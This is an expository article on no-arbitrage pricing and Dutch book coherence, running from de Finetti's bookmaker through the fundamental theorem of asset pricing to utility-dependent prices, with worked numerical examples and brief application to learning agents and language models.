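# No-arbitrage pricing as a model of coherence in learning agents

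## Beliefs as prices and the bets that exploit them

No-arbitrage pricing assumes that prices should not let a trader make money without risk. Financial economists use it to value options and other contracts whose payoff depends on an uncertain event. Philosophers and statisticians had reached the same idea earlier by treating a person's degrees of belief as the odds at which that person will bet, and asking whether an opponent could win for certain. Computer scientists have since applied the test to agents that learn, from idealised reasoners about mathematics to the language models behind chatbots. An agent counts as coherent if nobody can trade against its beliefs and profit without risk. It is open to dispute whether pressure against exploitation gives a learning agent probabilities of its own, as a person has an opinion about tomorrow's weather, or only makes its prices consistent with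 one another.

### Claims, prices and sure losses

A claim is a contract that pays 1 unit, such as a dollar or a point in a game, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Its price is what the buyer pays now. A trader can also sell a claim without owning one, which is called selling short. The seller collects the price now and owes 1 unit if the event happens. Someone who sells short at 0.3 therefore gains 0.3 if the event does not happen and loses 0.7 if it does. A portfolio is a list of positions, with positive quantities for claims bought and negative quantities for claims sold short. A position of *x* claims at price *p* gains *x*(1 − *p*) if the event happens and −*xp* if it does not, and the portfolio's gain is the sum over its positions.

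Suppose Ash and Birch are running for a single seat, with other candidates also in the race. An agent quotes 0.6 for the claim that Ash wins and 0.6 for the claim that Birch wins, and will trade at those prices. A trader sells the agent one of each and collects 1.2. At most one of them can win, so the trader pays out at most 1. The agent loses 0.2 if Ash or Birch wins, and 1.2 if somebody else does. The trader can find this bet from the agent's prices alone, without any opinion about the election.

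A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair at the agent's own prices, that together make the agent lose in every outcome. Prices are coherent if they allow no Dutch book.

Arbitrage is a slightly wider notion than a Dutch book. It means a set of trades that costs nothing or less, never loses, and gains in at least one possible outcome. If the agent quotes 0 for a third candidate, Cole, who has some chance of winning, a trader can take the Cole claim for free. That is an arbitrage but not a Dutch book, because the agent breaks even whenever Cole loses. Maggis (2023), in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*, distinguishes the two notions and shows that coherence is a weaker requirement than the absence of arbitrage. Other papers use the terms differently. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, reserve "arbitrage" for the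 sure loss, while the opening theorem of Albanese (2026), in *Constructive Probability*, uses "coherence" for the stricter condition. With finitely many outcomes, the difference matters only when the prices give some possible outcome zero weight.

### De Finetti's bookmaker

In papers of 1931 and 1937, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed that a person's credence in an event, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, is the price in dollars at which they would as readily buy as sell a bet that pays $1 if the event happens. In an example of Hájek's, a person with credence ½ in heads values a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents. The English philosopher Frank Ramsey had mentioned the threat of a sure loss in passing in 1926.

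De Finetti recognized that a bet reflects a person's taste for risk as much as their beliefs. In the 1931 passage that Maggis translates, he addressed this by imagining someone who has to run a betting shop and accept any bet, in either direction, on the same terms. Nerves or greed might influence a single bet, but a whole list of two-way prices has to satisfy certain constraints whatever the bookmaker's temperament. De Finetti argued that these constraints are the theorems of probability.

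The most important of them takes only a few lines to derive. Let *A* and *B* be events that cannot both happen, and suppose the bookmaker's price for "*A* or *B*" is higher than the prices of *A* and *B* added together. A trader buys the claim on *A*, buys the claim on *B*, and sells the claim on "*A* or *B*". If either event happens, the trader collects 1 on one claim and owes 1 on another. If neither happens, no payment falls due. So the trader keeps the difference

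*p*(*A* or *B*) − *p*(*A*) − *p*(*B*)

in every outcome. If the price of "*A* or *B*" is too low, the trader reverses all three trades. Only equality is safe, and that equality is the addition rule. In the election, the rule would put the price of "Ash or Birch" at 1.2, and a contract that never pays more than 1 cannot be worth that.

Prices can also be too low. In *On the Probability Concept*, De Finetti (1933) considers a contest that must end in a win, a draw or a loss, with prices of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30. A competitor who buys a bet on each outcome, each paying 100 lire if that outcome happens, spends 90 lire in total and is certain to receive 100. Because the three outcomes cover every possibility, their prices must add up to exactly 1. Prices of 0.3 each for Ash and Birch would be safe, since someone else may win.

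Conversely, if prices follow the rules of probability, no Dutch book exists. Each bet then has an expected gain of zero under those probabilities, and so does any finite combination of bets, but a gain that is positive in every outcome cannot have an expected value of zero. Finance theorists arrived at essentially the same result in the 1970s and called it the fundamental theorem of asset pricing.

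De Finetti intended coherence to be a weak requirement. He compared probability theory to logic, in which the premises that Socrates is a tree and that trees are snakes imply that Socrates is a snake. He treated choosing sensible probabilities from among the coherent ones as a separate task. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the financial example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and whose beliefs are absurd but coherent.

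The derivation assumes that someone who accepts each bet separately will accept them all together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the counterexample of a person with four dollars who needs two for the bus. This person might take either of two $2 bets but refuse the pair, because losing both means walking home. Nau and McCardle deal with this by keeping the bets so small that no one bet changes how the agent feels about the next. They also let the agent quote a lower price for buying than for selling, so that it need not commit to a single number. Even with small stakes, the agent's prices still partly reflect its circumstances, and the problem is harder when the agent already has money riding on the event.

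### Scores in place of bets

A proper scoring rule can also test forecasts without a bookmaker. It scores them so that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their real credence. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 for rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, so a forecaster whose credence really is 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 to sound decisive would raise the expected score to 0.25, and any report other than 0.7 would raise it above 0.21.

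Albanese treats proper scoring rules as the decision-theoretic form of coherence. In the election example, forecasts of 0.6 for Ash and 0.6 for Birch earn a total Brier score of 0.52 if either wins and 0.72 if neither does. Lowering both forecasts to 0.5 gives a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.50 in all three cases, so the incoherent forecaster could have done better without knowing anything more about the candidates. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) extends a 2009 theorem by Predd and colleagues to prove the general result that moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones improves the total Brier score whatever happens.

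A trader can check an agent's prices for a Dutch book on the day the agent quotes them, whereas nobody can compute a Brier score until the outcome is known. This makes Dutch books useful for checking forecasts about distant dates, such as 2040. If the trader finds one, some other set of forecasts would score better whatever happens. But coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong, so finding no Dutch book doesn't guarantee accuracy.

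### Why a learning agent is harder than a bookmaker

De Finetti's bookmaker posts fixed prices, but a learner changes its prices as evidence comes in, so it can lose money in a new way. Suppose an agent quotes 0.2 for the claim that next week's poll will put Ash ahead. It also quotes 0.5 for a bet that Ash will win the election, with the bet cancelled and refunded if the poll doesn't put Ash ahead. But if the poll does put Ash ahead, the agent will then quote 0.6 for an Ash victory.

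A trader who knows all this buys the conditional claim at 0.5 and sells the agent a tenth of a claim on the poll for 0.02. If the poll is bad, the conditional bet is off and the trader keeps the 0.02. If the poll is good, the trader sells the Ash claim back at 0.6, gaining 0.1 whoever wins the seat. That gain covers the 0.1 owed to the agent on the poll, so the trader again keeps 0.02. The amounts come from Talbott (2008), *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*. The agent can avoid this loss by moving, when the evidence arrives, to the price it had already quoted conditional on that evidence, a rule philosophers call conditionalization. The trader's scheme depends on knowing beforehand how the agent will revise, and it is less clear what threatens a learner whose revisions nobody can predict.

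The bookmaker's prices must also respect every logical relation among the events, and no real agent can work all of those out. Someone who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved might price it at 0.9, and a better-informed trader could then buy the claim for a certain profit of 0.1. Yet 0.9 may be a more reasonable response to what this person knows than 1 would be, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues about cases of this kind. More computing power helps only to a point, because checking a whole set of prices for coherence is NP-complete, Dragonevskiy notes, which makes it as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can verify quickly. Logical induction, a theory of prices for mathematical claims not yet proved, handles this by limiting which traders the prices must withstand.

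An incoherent agent can refuse to gamble, or may never meet a trader sharp enough to offer the bets that exploit it. It could even profit from a generous trader. Hájek has pointed out that the same incoherent prices that permit a sure loss also permit a sure gain if the other party takes the opposite side, which he calls a "Czech Book". These replies would be hard to answer if the case against incoherence were simply that it costs money.

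Ramsey's remark suggests a better argument for coherence. He wrote that someone with incoherent credences would make choices that depended on "the precise form in which the options were offered". The agent in the election values "Ash or Birch" at no more than 1 when it comes as one contract and at 1.2 when it comes as two. On this reading, the lost money is a symptom of inconsistent valuation, which is a fault even if no trader exploits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts a version of this argument, provided the agent's credences govern how it values its options. That is a fair idealisation for a person, but it has to be shown for software that prints a probability when a user asks for one.

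### Where the traders come from

The absence of traders also matters in practice for a learning system, because nothing pushes its prices toward coherence unless the designer arranges for it. The designer can use no-arbitrage as a definition, a mechanism or a training pressure.

As a definition, no-arbitrage provides a standard for judging an agent's coherence. A researcher collects the agent's stated probabilities, calculates how much a trader could have won by betting at those odds, and reports the result, as Andrews and Sarkar do with language models. The researcher places no actual bets and does not change the agent.

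When no-arbitrage pricing is used as a mechanism, the learner contains a market in which many small traders buy and sell with their own budgets. Those that trade badly run out of money, and the learner's credence is the price the market settles on. That price need not match any single trader's estimate.

Used as a training pressure, the no-arbitrage condition changes the learner from outside. Dragonevskiy's training scheme has an artificial trader look for profitable bets against a language model and penalises the model for the trader's profit. The danger is that a model can easily escape the penalty, as the forecaster with the 150% stocks would every time.

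These arrangements differ enough that the word "coherent" can hide more than it tells. Five questions help to compare them.

1. Who quotes the prices? De Finetti had one person in mind. It may also be a crowd, or a program whose single number comes out of many competing parts.

2. Who may trade against them? De Finetti's bookmaker faces any opponent, however clever. Most learners face a narrower trader class, meaning the set of traders whose attempts at exploitation the prices must withstand, and they may be wide open to anyone outside it.

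3. In what unit do gains count, and when do the bets settle? De Finetti's bettors deal in lire and settle up once the result is in. A bet on an unproved theorem may wait forever, and a euro can be worth more to its owner in one outcome than in another.

4. What counts as exploitation? It could be a loss in every outcome, any arbitrage at all, or only a profit above some threshold. Andrews and Sarkar use the largest profit a trader can guarantee per unit staked. For the Ash and Birch prices that is 0.1, because the trader makes a certain 0.2 on two claims.

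5. Whose probabilities result? For de Finetti the question hardly arose, since the prices were the bookmaker's own and he recognised no further fact about belief behind them. It does arise for a machine. Andrews and Sarkar are careful to describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to anything the model believes.

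## A bookmaker with three outcomes: the fundamental theorem of asset pricing

De Finetti's bookmaker prices bets on events, which either happen or don't. The fundamental theorem of asset pricing extends his argument to financial contracts, most of which pay different amounts in different circumstances. According to the theorem, a set of prices allows no arbitrage exactly when some probability distribution gives every outcome a positive probability and makes each contract's price equal to its expected payoff.

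This example has two contracts and three possible outcomes, called states in finance. A bond costs 1 today and pays 1 in every state, so the interest rate is zero. A share of stock costs 0.8 and pays 2 in state 1, 1 in state 2 and nothing in state 3. One agent quotes both prices and will buy or sell any quantity at those prices with anyone. Gains are measured in dollars, and both contracts settle on the day the state becomes known. Exploitation here means any arbitrage, so the test is slightly stricter than de Finetti's.

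If weights *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ on the three states are to reproduce the two prices, they must satisfy

*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃ = 1 (the bond)

2*q*₁ + *q*₂ = 0.8 (the stock)

Two equations cannot determine three unknowns, so the solutions have the form (*t*, 0.8 − 2*t*, 0.2 + *t*). All three weights are positive when *t* lies strictly between 0 and 0.4.

Suppose the agent also quotes a price of 0.5 for the state-1 claim. No value of *t* in the permitted range gives that price, so by the theorem there must be an arbitrage. A trader sells the agent the claim and buys half a share.

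| Trade | Cash today | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the state-1 claim | +0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy half a share | −0.4 | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Total | +0.1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |

The trader keeps 0.1 today, owes nothing on balance later, and collects another 0.5 in state 2.

In general, let there be finitely many states *s* and finitely many contracts, one of them the bond. Contract *k* costs *p*ₖ and pays *X*ₖ(*s*) in state *s*. The prices allow no arbitrage if and only if there are weights *q*(*s*), all positive and adding up to 1, such that

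*p*ₖ = Σₛ *q*(*s*) *X*ₖ(*s*) for every contract *k*.

Finance theorists call these weights risk-neutral probabilities. Someone who held them as beliefs and did not mind risk would consider every price fair. An agent who dislikes risk can quote the same prices while holding different beliefs.

### The proof

The proof in one direction is the same as for de Finetti's bookmaker. Every portfolio has an expected gain of zero under the weights. An arbitrage gains in some state and loses in none, so its expected gain would be positive if every state has a positive weight, which is impossible.

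The other direction needs some geometry. We can write a portfolio's gains as a list of numbers, one for each state, and treat the list as a point in space. The bond gains nothing in any state, and one share gains (1.2, 0.2, −0.8). A trader can buy or sell any amount, so the achievable gains form a straight line through the origin. With more contracts, they form a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. We call the set of achievable gains *V*.

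1. Let *K* be the set of all lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. With three states it is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If *V* contained an arbitrage, dividing its gains by their sum would give a point of *K*. So if there is no arbitrage, *V* and *K* never meet.

2. *K* is closed and bounded and *V* is closed, so there is a shortest distance between them, and it is greater than zero. Pick points *k*\* in *K* and *v*\* in *V* at that distance, and let *q* = *k*\* − *v*\*.

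3. The arrow *q* is at right angles to *V*, since otherwise sliding *v*\* along *V* would shorten the gap. In symbols, Σₛ *q*(*s*)*v*(*s*) = 0 for every list of gains *v* within reach.

4. For any point *k* of *K*, the product *q*·*k* is at least *q*·*k*\*, since otherwise moving from *k*\* towards *k* would shorten the gap. And *q*·*k*\* equals *q*·*q* + *q*·*v*\*, which is the squared length of *q* plus zero, a positive number. At the corner of *K* that belongs to state *s*, *q*·*k* is simply *q*(*s*). So every *q*(*s*) is positive.

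5. Divide *q* by the sum of its entries so that they add up to 1. By step 3 every contract has an expected gain of zero, which makes its price equal to its expected payoff.

In the example, the closest points are (58/81, 23/81, 0) on the triangle and (42/81, 7/81, −28/81) on the line. Their difference, rescaled, is (4/15, 4/15, 7/15), which is the solution with *t* = 4/15. It gives the stock its correct price, 2 × 4/15 + 4/15 = 0.8. The proof produces this solution rather than another only because it uses Euclidean distance, so it would be a mistake to read the result as the agent's opinion.

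Albanese gives this argument for comparison but prefers to use Farkas' lemma, a result about when linear equations have a solution with no negative entries. If they have none, some combination of the equations proves it, and in a market that combination is a trade. With the state-1 claim priced at 0.5, the equations force *q*₁ = 0.5 and therefore *q*₂ = −0.2. The trader's portfolio pays 0.5 in state 2 and nothing in the other states, so its price is 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1, meaning the agent pays the trader 0.1 to take it.

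Farkas' lemma alone allows weights of zero, so Albanese applies it once for each state, each time finding weights that are positive at that state, and adds up the results. In the example, every state has a positive weight in at least one of (0.4, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0.8, 0.2), so their average, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), has no zeros. The advantage is that each application comes with an algorithm that stops after at most *m*2ᵐ steps for *m* states and produces either a set of weights or an explicit arbitrage, which anyone can check by adding up a few numbers.

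### When several distributions fit the same prices

The prices of the bond and the stock don't determine *t*, so the state-1 claim could trade at any price between 0 and 0.4 without creating an arbitrage. The upper limit is 0.4 because half a share costs that much and always pays at least as much as the claim, so nobody should pay more for the claim. The lower limit is 0 because no portfolio of the bond and the stock that always pays at most as much as the claim costs more than 0. The same reasoning puts the state-2 claim between 0 and 0.8 and the state-3 claim between 0.2 and 0.6. Maggis proves that such limits are always the lowest and highest expected payoffs among the distributions that fit the existing prices.

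Other payoffs have only one possible price. A contract paying 3, 2 and 1 in the three states pays the same as a bond and a share together, so it must cost 1.8, and every permitted value of *t* gives this price.

A market is complete if traders can build every pattern of payoffs from the available contracts. Adding an option to buy a share for 1 on the settlement date would complete this one. The option is worth using only in state 1, where it gains 1, so it has the same payoff as the state-1 claim. If it trades at 0.3, then *t* must be 0.3 and the weights must be (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). A trader can now build the state-2 claim by buying a share and selling two options, for 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which matches its weight. Albanese proves that the weights are unique exactly when the market is complete. In an incomplete market, any price quoted for a payoff that traders cannot build is "an assumption about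 the market and not a consequence of it".

This limits what anyone can infer about an agent from its prices. An observer who sees prices of 1 for the bond and 0.8 for the stock cannot tell whether the agent gives state 1 a probability of 0.05 or 0.35, or has never considered its probability. The theorem guarantees that some distribution fits the prices, but the agent need not have used one to set them. De Finetti's bookmaker avoids this ambiguity only by quoting a price on every event.

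### Zero weights and infinitely many states

If the agent prices the state-1 claim at 0.4, the trader who sells it and buys half a share now nets nothing today, but collects 0.5 in state 2 and never loses. This trade is an arbitrage but not a Dutch book, like the free claim on Cole in the election. The only weights that fit these prices are (0.4, 0, 0.6), which put zero on state 2.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2006), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Prevision and Asset Pricing*, state this difference as two parallel theorems. Coherence, de Finetti's standard, requires weights that are never negative. The absence of arbitrage is stricter and requires positive weights on every state except those the user has declared "null", meaning too negligible to matter. When a bookmaker adds a new contract, coherence allows any price from 0 to 0.4 inclusive here, but only prices strictly between 0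 and 0.4 are sure to meet the stricter standard. If the user declares state 2 null, a price of 0.4 is also allowed. The stricter standard therefore includes a judgement about what is possible, which de Finetti left to the bookmaker.

With infinitely many states, the two standards differ more. In one of their examples, a contract pays 1/*n* if a randomly chosen positive whole number is *n*, and the bookmaker prices it at 0. Anyone who takes it gains in every state. But the gain can be arbitrarily small, so there is no positive amount that the bookmaker is sure to lose, and the price is coherent by de Finetti's definition. Declaring some events null doesn't help here. A distribution that fits this price must give each number a probability of zero and all of them together a probability of 1. Mathematicians call such a distribution finitely additive, because the addition rule holds for finitely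 many events at a time but fails for infinitely many.

Even ruling out arbitrage does not exclude every distribution of this kind. Suppose the bookmaker prices the claim on each single number at 0, and everyone agrees to ignore gains confined to finitely many numbers. Then no single portfolio is an arbitrage. But a trader can pay 1/*m* for a portfolio that pays 1/*n* if the number is *n*, for each *n* up to *m*, and 1/*m* if the number is larger. With a large *m*, the trader pays almost nothing and still receives at least 1/*n*, whatever the number *n* is. The economist David Kreps called such a series of ever-better trades a free lunch. Schervish and colleagues show that prices that allow no free lunch also obey the addition rule for infinitely many events.

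The distinction would matter to an agent that learns. In *Two Versions of the Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, Berti, Pratelli and Rigo defend finitely additive probabilities because these give arbitrage-free prices and sometimes exist when ordinary ones do not. But they concede that such probabilities do not determine conditional probabilities, so the agent would have no definite price to move to when evidence arrives.

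### Prices that change before settlement

Suppose the stock trades again tomorrow, after some news. Good news rules out state 3 and bad news confirms it. Everyone already knows that a share will cost 1.6 after good news and 0 after bad. Today's price of 0.8 then requires a weight of 0.5 on good news, since 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. After good news, a share pays 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, so a price of 1.6 requires a weight of 0.6 on state 1. Multiplying the weights from the two steps gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 for states 1, 2 and 3. The second round of trading has narrowed the possible distributions to one without a new contract.

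The extra trading date lets a trader build the state-1 claim out of bonds and shares. The trader spends 0.3 on 0.375 of a share. If the news is bad, the holding is worth nothing, and so is the claim. If the news is good, the holding is worth 0.6, and the trader borrows 1 to buy the rest of the share. On the settlement date the share pays 2 in state 1 or 1 in state 2, so after repaying the loan the trader has 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2.

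Pricing by expected value is much older than this trick. According to Schachermayer's *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* (2010), actuaries had done it for centuries, and Louis Bachelier applied it to stock prices in 1900. Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton added the idea of reproducing an option by repeated trading. Michael Harrison and Stanley Pliska then proved the general theorem for finitely many states and dates. There is no arbitrage if and only if some probability distribution, positive on every possible state, makes prices a martingale, meaning that each contract's price today is its expected price tomorrow, given what people know today. (With interest, this applies to discounted prices.) Schachermayer warns against taking complete markets of this kind too literally. The example depends on knowing the figure of 1.6 in advance.

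For claims on events, the martingale property amounts to conditionalization. The state-1 claim costs 0.3 today and good news has a weight of 0.5, so after good news the claim should cost its conditional probability, 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Suppose the agent quotes 0.3 today but will quote only 0.5 after good news. A trader can sell the agent the state-1 claim for 0.3, buy half a claim on good news for 0.25, and keep the remaining 0.05 whatever the news. If the news is good, the half claim pays 0.5, which is enough to buy back the state-1 claim. If it is bad, the state-1 claim is worthless and the trader owes nothing.

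The converse also holds under suitable conditions. Catonini and Lanzani (2022) show that if an agent is offered a bet after every discovery, only Bayesian updating protects it from a sure loss. Gallow (2019) points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* that theorems like this need assumptions about which evidence might turn up. The example meets the usual requirement because good and bad news exclude each other.

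This case for conditionalization has a gap, though. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* discusses Ian Hacking's point that an agent can be coherent on each date separately without conditionalizing. Prices of 0.3 today and 0.5 tomorrow can each be part of a coherent set. As with the election poll, the trader has to know the revision in advance to guarantee a profit from it. The many-period theorem assumes this knowledge by treating tomorrow's price as a known function of the news. If nobody can predict a learner's revisions, the theorem requires the new prices to be coherent but doesn't restrict how they relate to the old ones.

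### Wentworth's missing link

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, argued in 2019 that the theorem supplies a missing step in the usual case for expected utility. The case begins with choices among outcomes that are certain. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with, but less money. Preferences that avoid such circles can be summarised by a utility function, which gives better outcomes higher numbers. Dutch book arguments then assume that an agent values an uncertain prospect by a weighted sum of its possible values, and conclude that the weights should be probabilities. Neither argument explains why the agent should take a weighted sum. The complete class theorem, a result in statistics, gives a reason. So does the asset-pricing theorem, which Wentworth thought easier to follow, because an agent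 whose prices are not weighted sums of payoffs is open to arbitrage.

Wentworth gives an informal proof by counting equations. With *N* contracts and *M* states, finding an arbitrage means choosing *N* quantities to meet *M* + 1 conditions, one for the payoff in each state and one for the total cost. Finding weights means choosing *M* numbers to meet *N* conditions, one for each price. Systems usually have a solution when there are at least as many unknowns as conditions, so there should be an arbitrage if *N* is at least *M* + 1, and weights if *N* is at most *M*.

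The count gives the right answer for the bond and the stock. There are three states and two prices, and weights exist. But the count doesn't depend on what the prices are. If the stock's price rises to 2.5, the weights (1.5, −0.5, 0) still satisfy both equations, even though anyone can sell a share for 2.5 and never owe more than 2.

Wentworth noticed that the count allows negative weights and relied on the usual Dutch book arguments to exclude them. Those arguments aren't quite enough. With the stock back at 0.8, the weights (0.5, −0.2, 0.7) reproduce both prices, even though these prices allow no arbitrage. A trader could exploit the −0.2 only if someone quoted a price for the state-2 claim, and nobody has. We need to prove that at least one of the many solutions has no negative entries, and steps 2 to 4 of the geometric proof do this.

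The count can also indicate an arbitrage where none exists. If we add the state-1 claim at 0.3 and the state-2 claim at 0.2, there are four contracts for three states, so the count predicts an arbitrage, but the weights (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) fit all four prices. Consistent prices like these are the ordinary case in a market where traders have already corrected the prices, though Wentworth treated them as corner cases for the linear algebra to handle.

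Even with a full proof, the theorem only partly fills the hole. It starts from payoffs in definite amounts, which a ranking of sure outcomes doesn't provide. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 express the same ranking as 4, 1 and 0, but with the second set, a price of 0.8 would limit the weight on state 1 to at most 0.2 instead of 0.4. The theorem also assumes that a portfolio's price is the sum of its parts' prices. That assumption is already a good part of what it means to value things by a weighted sum, and it is the one that critics of Dutch book arguments have attacked most directly.

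### Bets in a bundle

Philosophers call this assumption the package principle. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) explicitly assumes that if someone ought to pay *X* for one bet and *Y* for another, they ought to pay *X* + *Y* for the two together. The traveller who needed two dollars for the bus violates this principle.

Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, locates the difficulty exactly. Let *V* stand for what a bet is worth to the agent, and let *A* and *B* be events that cannot both happen. The addition rule for credences needs two equalities:

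*V*(bet on *A*) + *V*(bet on *B*) = *V*(both bets) = *V*(bet on "*A* or *B*")

The second follows from consistency, since both bets together pay the same as the single bet in every state. The first does not follow, because a consistent agent can value the bundle below the sum of its parts, keep that value however a trader describes the bundle, and turn down the losing combination. This also weakens Ramsey's complaint about incoherent credences, because such an agent's choices do not depend on how anyone presents the options.

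Armendt replies by asking why the bundle should be worth less. The most likely reason is that two losses at once hurt more than twice as much as one. But then doubling the stake on a single bet should matter in the same way, and someone who would risk $1 to win $6 might refuse to risk $2 to win $12. So the objection is to the assumption that one degree of belief fixes the odds at every stake. Keeping all the bets small, as Nau and McCardle do, avoids most of this problem. A trader who deals in thousandths of a state-1 claim still makes a sure profit of 0.0001 on each, and sums that small change few agents' needs.

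Armendt admits that this reply covers only bundles worth less than their parts. It doesn't cover a buyer who pays more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones covering the same risks. Small stakes also don't help when an old bet interferes with a new one. In an example from *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, someone who has already bet heavily that she will buy no more bets today would refuse even the smallest further bet at a fair price.

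Another solution is to set separate prices for buying and selling. The statistician Peter Walley built a general theory of probability on such prices, in which an agent's credence can be an interval with the two prices as its ends. A looser form of the theorem, which Maggis quotes from Robert Nau, still holds. It states that there is no arbitrage exactly when, under some probability distribution, every expected payoff lies between the buying and the selling price.

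The three-state market shows how far this relaxes the package principle. Let the agent keep its two-way prices on the bond and the stock, and for other contracts quote the widest gap between buying and selling prices those permit. It will buy the state-1 claim at 0 and sell it at 0.4, and buy the state-2 claim at 0 and sell it at 0.8. But it should be willing to pay 0.4 for a contract that pays 1 in state 1 or state 2, because that contract always pays at least as much as half a share. So the agent offers nothing for either claim alone and 0.4 for the pair, and no trader can exploit the difference. The traveller has the reverse problem, with two bets worth less together than apart, and Walley's rules do not permit that. Someone who quotes buying prices for several bets must still be ready to take all of them at once, so the traveller has to lower each price until losing every bet would leave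 enough for the bus.

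## An investor with something at stake: prices mix beliefs with the value of money

Keeping bets small stops one bet from interfering with the next, but the price an agent will pay still depends on what it already owns. A farmer who would lose half a harvest in a drought has good reason to pay more than the expected payoff for a claim that pays out in a drought, because the money would arrive when the farmer needs it most. Anyone who treated that price as the farmer's credence in a drought would overestimate the credence.

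### The price of a small bet

Suppose a farmer called Vera will have wealth of $100,000 if the summer is dry and $200,000 if it is wet, and she thinks the two equally likely. Her utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her. Her marginal utility, the value to her of one more dollar, is proportional to 1/*w* at wealth *w*. An extra dollar is therefore worth twice as much to her in a dry summer as in a wet one.

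In general, let *p*(*s*) be an agent's credence in state *s*, *w*(*s*) the agent's wealth there, and *u*′ marginal utility. If the agent buys a small number *a* of claims on state *s* at price *q*, wealth rises by *a*(1 − *q*) in that state and falls by *aq* in every other. Expected utility changes by approximately

*a* [*p*(*s*)*u*′(*w*(*s*)) − *q* Σₜ *p*(*t*)*u*′(*w*(*t*))].

The agent is equally willing to buy and to sell when the bracket is zero, which happens at the price

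*q*(*s*) = *p*(*s*)*u*′(*w*(*s*)) / Σₜ *p*(*t*)*u*′(*w*(*t*)).

Nau and McCardle interpret risk-neutral probabilities as proportional to credence times marginal utility. For Vera, the products are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for a dry summer and 0.5 × ½ = 0.25 for a wet one. Dividing each by their sum gives her prices, 2/3 for dry and 1/3 for wet.

Her prices are positive and add up to 1, so nobody can exploit them, but we can learn very little about her beliefs from them. Someone with the same utility function would quote the same prices if they had equal wealth in both states and a credence of 2/3 in a dry summer, or if they had a credence of 0.8 and twice as much wealth in dry summers as in wet ones.

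A proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Vera has to pay her Brier score in dollars. If she reports her real credence of 0.5, she pays 25 cents whatever the weather. If she reports 2/3, she pays 11 cents in a dry summer and 44 cents in a wet one. Reporting 2/3 costs her more on average, but it maximises her expected utility because she makes the larger payment in the wet summer, when she can better afford it. Under a proper scoring rule, reporting her real credence is her best choice only if a dollar is worth the same to her in both states.

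Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed in 1988 that this mixing occurs with virtually every method that pays people for their probabilities, including lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes, whenever the person's wealth is correlated with the event. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, likewise show that utility can affect people's answers through more than the payments they receive for answering. This problem is common because the people whose probabilities we most want often have money or a reputation that depends on the event.

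### The option to wait

Nau and McCardle describe a company considering a new plant. The plant costs $104 now and will return $180 next year if conditions are good and $60 if they are bad. The manager gives each outcome a credence of 0.5. A security already on the market costs $20 and pays $36 in good conditions and $12 in bad ones. The company can borrow and lend at 8%.

Building now for $104 is a bad idea, since five shares of the security pay exactly what the plant would and cost only $100. But the company can also buy a licence that lets it wait a year and see how conditions turn out before building for $112.32, which is $104 plus interest. It would build if conditions were good, making $67.68, and otherwise do nothing.

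The licence is riskier than the security because it pays nothing in bad conditions, when the security still pays $12. A common mistake is to discount the licence's expected payoff at the security's expected return anyway. The manager expects $24 from a $20 share, a return of 20%, and discounting at that rate would value the licence at 0.5 × 67.68 / 1.2 = $28.20.

The market's own weight on good conditions, π, comes from the price of the security:

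20 = (36π + 12(1 − π)) / 1.08, so π = 0.4.

With that weight and the 8% interest rate, the licence is worth 0.4 × 67.68 / 1.08 = $25.07. A trader can reproduce its payoffs for that amount.

| Trade | Cost today | Good conditions | Bad conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 2.82 shares | $56.40 | +$101.52 | +$33.84 |
| Borrow $31.33 at 8% | −$31.33 | −$33.84 | −$33.84 |
| Total | $25.07 | +$67.68 | $0 |

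The valuation does not depend on the credence of 0.5, so a manager who paid $28 for the licence would overpay by almost $3, however optimistic they were about conditions.

It does affect how many shares the manager should hold. Nau and McCardle give the manager an exponential utility function with a "risk tolerance" of $200, which roughly describes someone who would just about accept a coin toss to win $200 or lose $100. Each share, bought with borrowed money, makes the manager $24 richer in good conditions than in bad ones. The manager therefore keeps buying until an extra dollar in good conditions has lost enough of its value to bring the manager's own price down to 0.4. With *s* shares, this requires

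0.4 / 0.6 = (0.5 / 0.5) × e^(−24*s*/200),

which gives *s* = 3.38. If the licence then comes up for less than $25.07, the manager should buy it and sell 2.82 of the shares. Next year's wealth is the same as before in both states, and there is cash left over today.

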